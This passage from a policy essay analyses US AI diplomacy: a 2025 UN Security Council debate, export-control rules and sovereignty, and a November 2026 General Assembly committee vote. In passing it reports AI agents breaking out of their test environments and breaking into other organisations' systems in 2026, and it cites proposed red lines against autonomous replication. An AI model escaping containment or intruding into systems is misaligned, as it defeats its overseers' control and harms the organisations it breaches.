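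Kratsios can reconcile most of this with his speech by separating dangers that testers can measure now from what he called "hypothetical risks" at the CSIS event. A government can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but testing for a future loss of control is much harder. The distinction is sensible, but it does not justify calling concern about loss of control an ideological fixation, since the plan funds research on the same problem. The distinction has also become harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

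### Premise 4: American technology brings shared prosperity and security

Kratsios told the Senate that foreign adoption of American AI was "as critical to maintaining global leadership" as having the best frontier models. Other countries may gain as well, and in Incheon he presented the packages as an opportunity for mutual benefit.

Critics thought the plan left other countries too small a role. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected that the plan defined the rest of the world as a market. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* described a strategy of creating dependence on American products, in which partners appeared mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

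Kratsios's argument about Huawei supports part of this criticism. He said it would be a "huge problem" if governments ran public services on models that were not American. If relying on a foreign supplier for such services is dangerous, a government in Asia or Latin America has reason to worry about American suppliers too. In Incheon he answered that American property rights, freedom and even "endless lawsuits" protect customers. Courts give a foreign customer some protection against an American company, but much less against a decision by the American government to stop exports.

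The word "sovereignty" causes confusion here because it can mean either that no outside body makes a state's rules or that no foreign supplier can switch off its AI. Kratsios defended the first kind of sovereignty at the Council. The "sovereign AI ecosystems" he offered allies, built with American technology, provide only limited independence from suppliers.

A country's dependence on the United States varies with the American AI technology it uses. It can keep an open-weight model it has downloaded even if US policy changes. It can also keep using chips it already owns, but will need replacements. If it rents a cloud service, the supplier can cut it off immediately.

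An American chip deal with Qatar in November 2026 shows how much control a supplier's government can keep over another country's computing power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets conditions on physical and remote access and on customer identity checks, and American officials will monitor compliance.

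The other decision was a new export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a higher risk that the chips would end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia therefore needs Washington's permission for its chips, while an American competitor there may not. The bureau has a real security reason, but the rule also shows that a supplier state can change the terms whenever it likes.

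The best defence of the American offer is that hardly any country can be independent in this sense. The United States and its allies control many of the components needed to make advanced chips, so most governments can only choose whom to depend on. They may reasonably prefer American suppliers to Chinese ones. This is a reason to buy American technology, but it doesn't show that buying it makes a country sovereign.

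The June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led AI consortium, introduced another phrase, "innovation sovereignty". *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that the US under secretary of state for economic affairs used the summit to promote a shared international commitment on the future of AI. On its face, the phrase shifts attention from who owns the technology to who is free to build with it, and a country could have plenty of that freedom while running everything on imported chips.

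### Rules, or who makes them

The administration supports some rules that cross borders. It sets licence conditions for chips in Malaysia and data centres in Qatar, and through Executive Order 14320 it seeks to have American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. For companies and governments that need American chips, these rules are more binding than anything the UN had proposed.

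The administration has been gentler with American developers. The White House accord of September 2026 set voluntary commitments for AI companies at home. These are similar in form to the international "codes of conduct" that the AI Action Plan had dismissed as vague, and the most important difference is that Washington arranged them. The accord suggests that the administration cares a great deal about who makes the rules. But because the commitments are voluntary, it also suggests a reluctance to bind American AI developers even without an international body involved.

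## What other delegations said

According to the United Nations transcript, eleven of the Council's fifteen members spoke before Kratsios on 24 September 2025 (South Korea, Somalia, Slovenia, Greece, the United Kingdom, Algeria, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Pakistan and China), and only Denmark, Russia and France spoke after him. So most of what Council members said about AI governance that day was not a reaction to the American speech, although news reports that quote them side by side can make it look like one.

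The sharpest criticism of American policy came just before Kratsios spoke. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, told states to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism" and to stop "erecting high fences around a small yard". The Biden administration had used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for its export controls on advanced chips, so Ma was criticizing chip policy under two presidents.

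### Did anyone answer him?

Nearly 70 speakers followed Kratsios over the three days. None answered him by name or took up his offer of American technology.

Two delegations may have been alluding to the United States, though their remarks would fit several other countries equally well. On the second day, Kenya's information minister said that AI in warfare "cannot be shaped by unilateral ambition", according to the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council*. On the third, Canada's representative feared that growing rivalry would lead states to "eschew cooperation in favor of domination", according to the United Nations' *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*. Kenya's minister was talking about war, which was not the subject of Kratsios's rejection. Canada's representative said in the same speech that Canada had endorsed and supported an American-led declaration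 on the responsible military use of AI.

The later speakers who mentioned American AI diplomacy usually meant this older kind. Israel noted it had endorsed the military declaration, and Uzbekistan listed a US-initiated resolution among the General Assembly texts on AI it had supported.

The silence is weak evidence of what governments thought of the speech, because ministers at these debates mostly read out short prepared texts. Delegations were willing to criticize other countries, though. Ukraine and Germany attacked Russia's conduct of the war, Malaysia accused Israel of using AI to commit genocide in Gaza, and Pakistan asked for a second turn on the last day to answer India. A delegation that badly wanted to rebut Kratsios could have. Many may have seen little to gain from quarreling with the United States, especially as the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue already existed.

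Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, responded more directly the next day, outside the chamber. According to NBC News, he called for a shared global vision of AI, with the UN as the legitimate place to develop it, and said that multilateral institutions needed defending now that they were under attack. Spain had helped negotiate the two new bodies, so it had more reason than most to object. Its foreign minister spoke in the Council the same day and also defended them, but did not mention the United States.

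### What the other Council members wanted

Six of the other fourteen members welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in their speeches: China, France, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama and Russia. The six include three of the five permanent members. Algeria said the Global Dialogue would fail unless it dealt with sovereignty, security and development.

China and Pakistan wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance. Ma said China supported a "central role" for the UN, with norms and technical standards based on broad consensus. He also recalled China's proposal for a new global AI cooperation organisation, which Belarus endorsed the next day. Pakistan's defence minister said AI governance must be "anchored in the legitimacy of the United Nations system" and must not become a tool of coercion or monopoly. He wanted a ban on military applications without meaningful human control,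 citing that year's fighting between India and Pakistan. He said it was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, against another.

Panama and Sierra Leone asked for more than a forum for discussion. Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needed "an international regulatory framework" for developing and deploying AI, and that the Council should promote international standards for the "independent auditing" of AI systems. This is close to what Kratsios seems to have feared, although the minister did not say who would conduct the audits or what would happen to a company that failed one. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework because few countries and companies build and regulate AI, while the rest of the world has to live with the consequences.

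The Europeans on the Council used similar language but were vaguer about institutions. Denmark supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance". France wanted a "common governance architecture" based on international law and human rights, and argued that separate sets of rules would lead to competition between rival models and a wider digital divide. The United States took nearly the opposite view, preferring to leave the rules to each country. Greece wanted the Council to have the largest role. Its prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that the Council had once risen to meet the challenge of nuclear weapons and must now "rise to govern the age of AI". Slovenia, more practically, asked for the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI.

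Britain's position differed somewhat from theirs. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was on the horizon and that there was "only one way forward, resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. His examples were Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. He called for new safeguards and respect for international law, but he did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. A government can do most of what Lammy described with its own researchers and willing partners. In that respect his speech was the closest on the Council to the American one, though he took seriously the risks that Kratsios dismissed.

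Somalia and Algeria saw dependency as the danger. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold the technology and control the data. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. He said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for military AI.

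Both men cared about sovereignty as much as Kratsios did but drew the opposite conclusion from it. A country with few data centres and no AI law gains little from governing AI alone, because the decisions that affect it are made in other countries. Somalia therefore wanted clear global standards as well as home-grown technology. The American export packages might supply some of the missing hardware, but they would also increase the reliance on foreigners that Somalia's president complained about.

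### Proposals from outside the Council

The states that spoke after the Council members offered more specific ideas. António Costa, president of the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, described the EU's AI Act as the first comprehensive framework of its kind and called for "the same ambition at international level". His speech was probably the most direct contradiction of Kratsios, who had attacked the European model in Incheon the month before. Costa did not say whether he wanted a treaty, an agency or similar laws in many countries.

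Guatemala's foreign minister suggested that the Council consider "red lines" for AI development that threatens peace. He gave three examples: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves; autonomous replication, in which they copy themselves without human permission; and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Bengio had told the Council about a public appeal for red lines the day before, but Guatemala went further by naming some and proposing that the Council, the only UN body that can bind every state, consider them.

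Morocco's representative proposed that the Council treat terrorists' AI capabilities the way it had treated weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. This was the clearest proposal in the debate for binding global rules, and the United States would have had trouble calling the method illegitimate, since it had co-sponsored resolution 1540. The proposal covered only terrorists and other armed groups, so it would not have applied to an American company selling a chatbot.

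Cambodia supported a dedicated UN body on AI under the Secretary-General "to ensure effective governance". Burundi wanted an international expert mechanism on AI risks to peace, and Lithuania wanted targeted sanctions on those who use AI to threaten peace. The Maldives asked for independent audits of high-risk systems. Singapore's foreign minister said an accident involving AI could cause states to misjudge each other and escalate, and he did not rule out a role for the Council in coordinating the response. His was one of the few speeches in the debate that described roughly the kind of problem that arose in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

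These proposals support the American objection more than Guterres's requests did, because several governments wanted international bodies to have real authority over AI. But they made their suggestions in speeches of a few minutes, none submitted a draft to the Council, and most spoke after Kratsios. No two governments proposed quite the same thing.

A smaller number of states shared some of the American worries. India said that "stigmatization of technologies should be avoided" and that nobody should restrict access to technology for development. Israel also objected to stigmatizing AI and wanted a cautious approach to constraints on military uses. Latvia's foreign minister listed support for innovation first and said "we should not halt the progress". Turkey did not want efforts on responsible use to hamper research.

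The four agreed with Kratsios that bad rules could do harm, but they thought governments should try to write good international rules together. India supported collective efforts to regulate military AI "appropriately" and quoted its prime minister on the need for governance and standards. Latvia, which was about to join the Council, wanted global agreement on principles for military AI and promised to keep the subject on the agenda. Israel valued multilateral discussion and had taken part in the summits on military AI led by Korea and the Netherlands. Turkey called the UN "the perfect platform" for collaboration.

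Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the whole August resolution, might have gone further, but it did not speak in the debate.

### Russia's objection

Russia's representative, who spoke two places after Kratsios, also raised objections, but different ones. Russia found it hard to see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate. It also complained of "a clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" on the Council, and said those states might use the Council to impose rules that protected their lead in technology.

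Russia wanted a new UN mechanism on information security to address cyberattacks that use AI, and an expert group under an existing weapons convention to address autonomous weapons. It also wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to discuss military AI. Russia criticized the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 as closed to most developing countries. "Who will decide what is responsible use and what is not?" its representative asked, and answered that it would be the same small group of states.

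Russia and the United States both suspected that general talk of responsible AI would lead to others writing their rules, and both appealed to sovereignty. Russia said it expected AI developers to comply with national laws, which is compatible with the American view that countries should govern AI themselves.

But Kratsios objected to any international body making the rules, while Russia objected to bodies in which it thought the West had too much weight. Russia's representative asked colleagues not to assume that its view of the Council applied to the whole UN, which he said "can and should play a coordinating role". He welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and wanted universal agreements in which states took the lead. He also said that a race to build AI without enough attention to safety could pose an "existential risk to humanity's future", minutes after Kratsios had called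 such concerns an ideological fixation.

Fairness may not have been Russia's only motive. Russia could have vetoed any AI rules that a Western majority tried to impose on it in the Council. The expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement there too. By Russia's own account, the specialised bodies had not yet agreed on basic terms. Russia also lacks leading AI companies, so it has more to gain than the United States from a forum where every state has one vote. Still, a government can have selfish reasons for making a fair complaint, and many developing countries were absent from the summits.

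Russia and some other states preferred other venues. India wanted disarmament questions settled in the appropriate forums, and Brazil called the General Assembly the right place for international policy on AI. France and Switzerland wanted the Council to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere.

In three days of speeches, only the United States rejected global governance of AI. Some other speakers shared its doubt that the Council should make rules for AI, and its worry that regulation might hold the technology back.

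### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, Russia brought a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and includes every member state. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release. Drafts approved in committee go to the full Assembly for a final decision.

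The draft would confirm the UN as a place where states discuss how civilian AI can help development, and it addressed support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. On paper, this was less than many Western governments had asked for in the Council in 2025, but fewer than half of the 183 states that took part voted for it.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. EconoTimes does not give the full roll call, but it implies that the United States voted against the draft, because it describes objections from the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada and then says that Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway "also" voted against. The reported American objection was milder than the speech in New York, since it concerned the wording of the text and could also have come from a government that accepted global governance.

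It was also not unusual for the United States to vote no in this committee. It opposed several other development drafts that week, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports. Only Argentina and Israel joined it against a text on trade and development, which passed by 134 votes to three. The United States also voted against a draft on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 to three, because the text referred to meetings hosted in Tehran. On AI, by contrast, dozens of states voted with the United States.

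Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before states had discussed the substance. The EU was objecting to the procedure, not to global governance, which Costa had asked for in the Council the year before. Spain, an EU member, had helped create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

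Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. That argument is a little circular, because Britain had helped to break the consensus, but the vote did mark a change, since the Assembly had adopted its main AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 without one. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The reasons for Japan's vote are less clear. In the 2025 debate, Japan had called for "an appropriate international AI governance structure" and pointed to the Hiroshima process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that it had launched through the Group of Seven. Hostility to international rules therefore probably does not explain Japan's vote either.

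Russia's authorship must have lost the draft some votes while the war in Ukraine continued, although it does not appear in any of the reported objections. Moscow presented the result as a victory over the West. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes the deputy ambassador Dmitry Chumakov on the opposition of Western countries in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). In Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, Chumakov says the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations.

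Some supporters and abstainers had more practical concerns. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.
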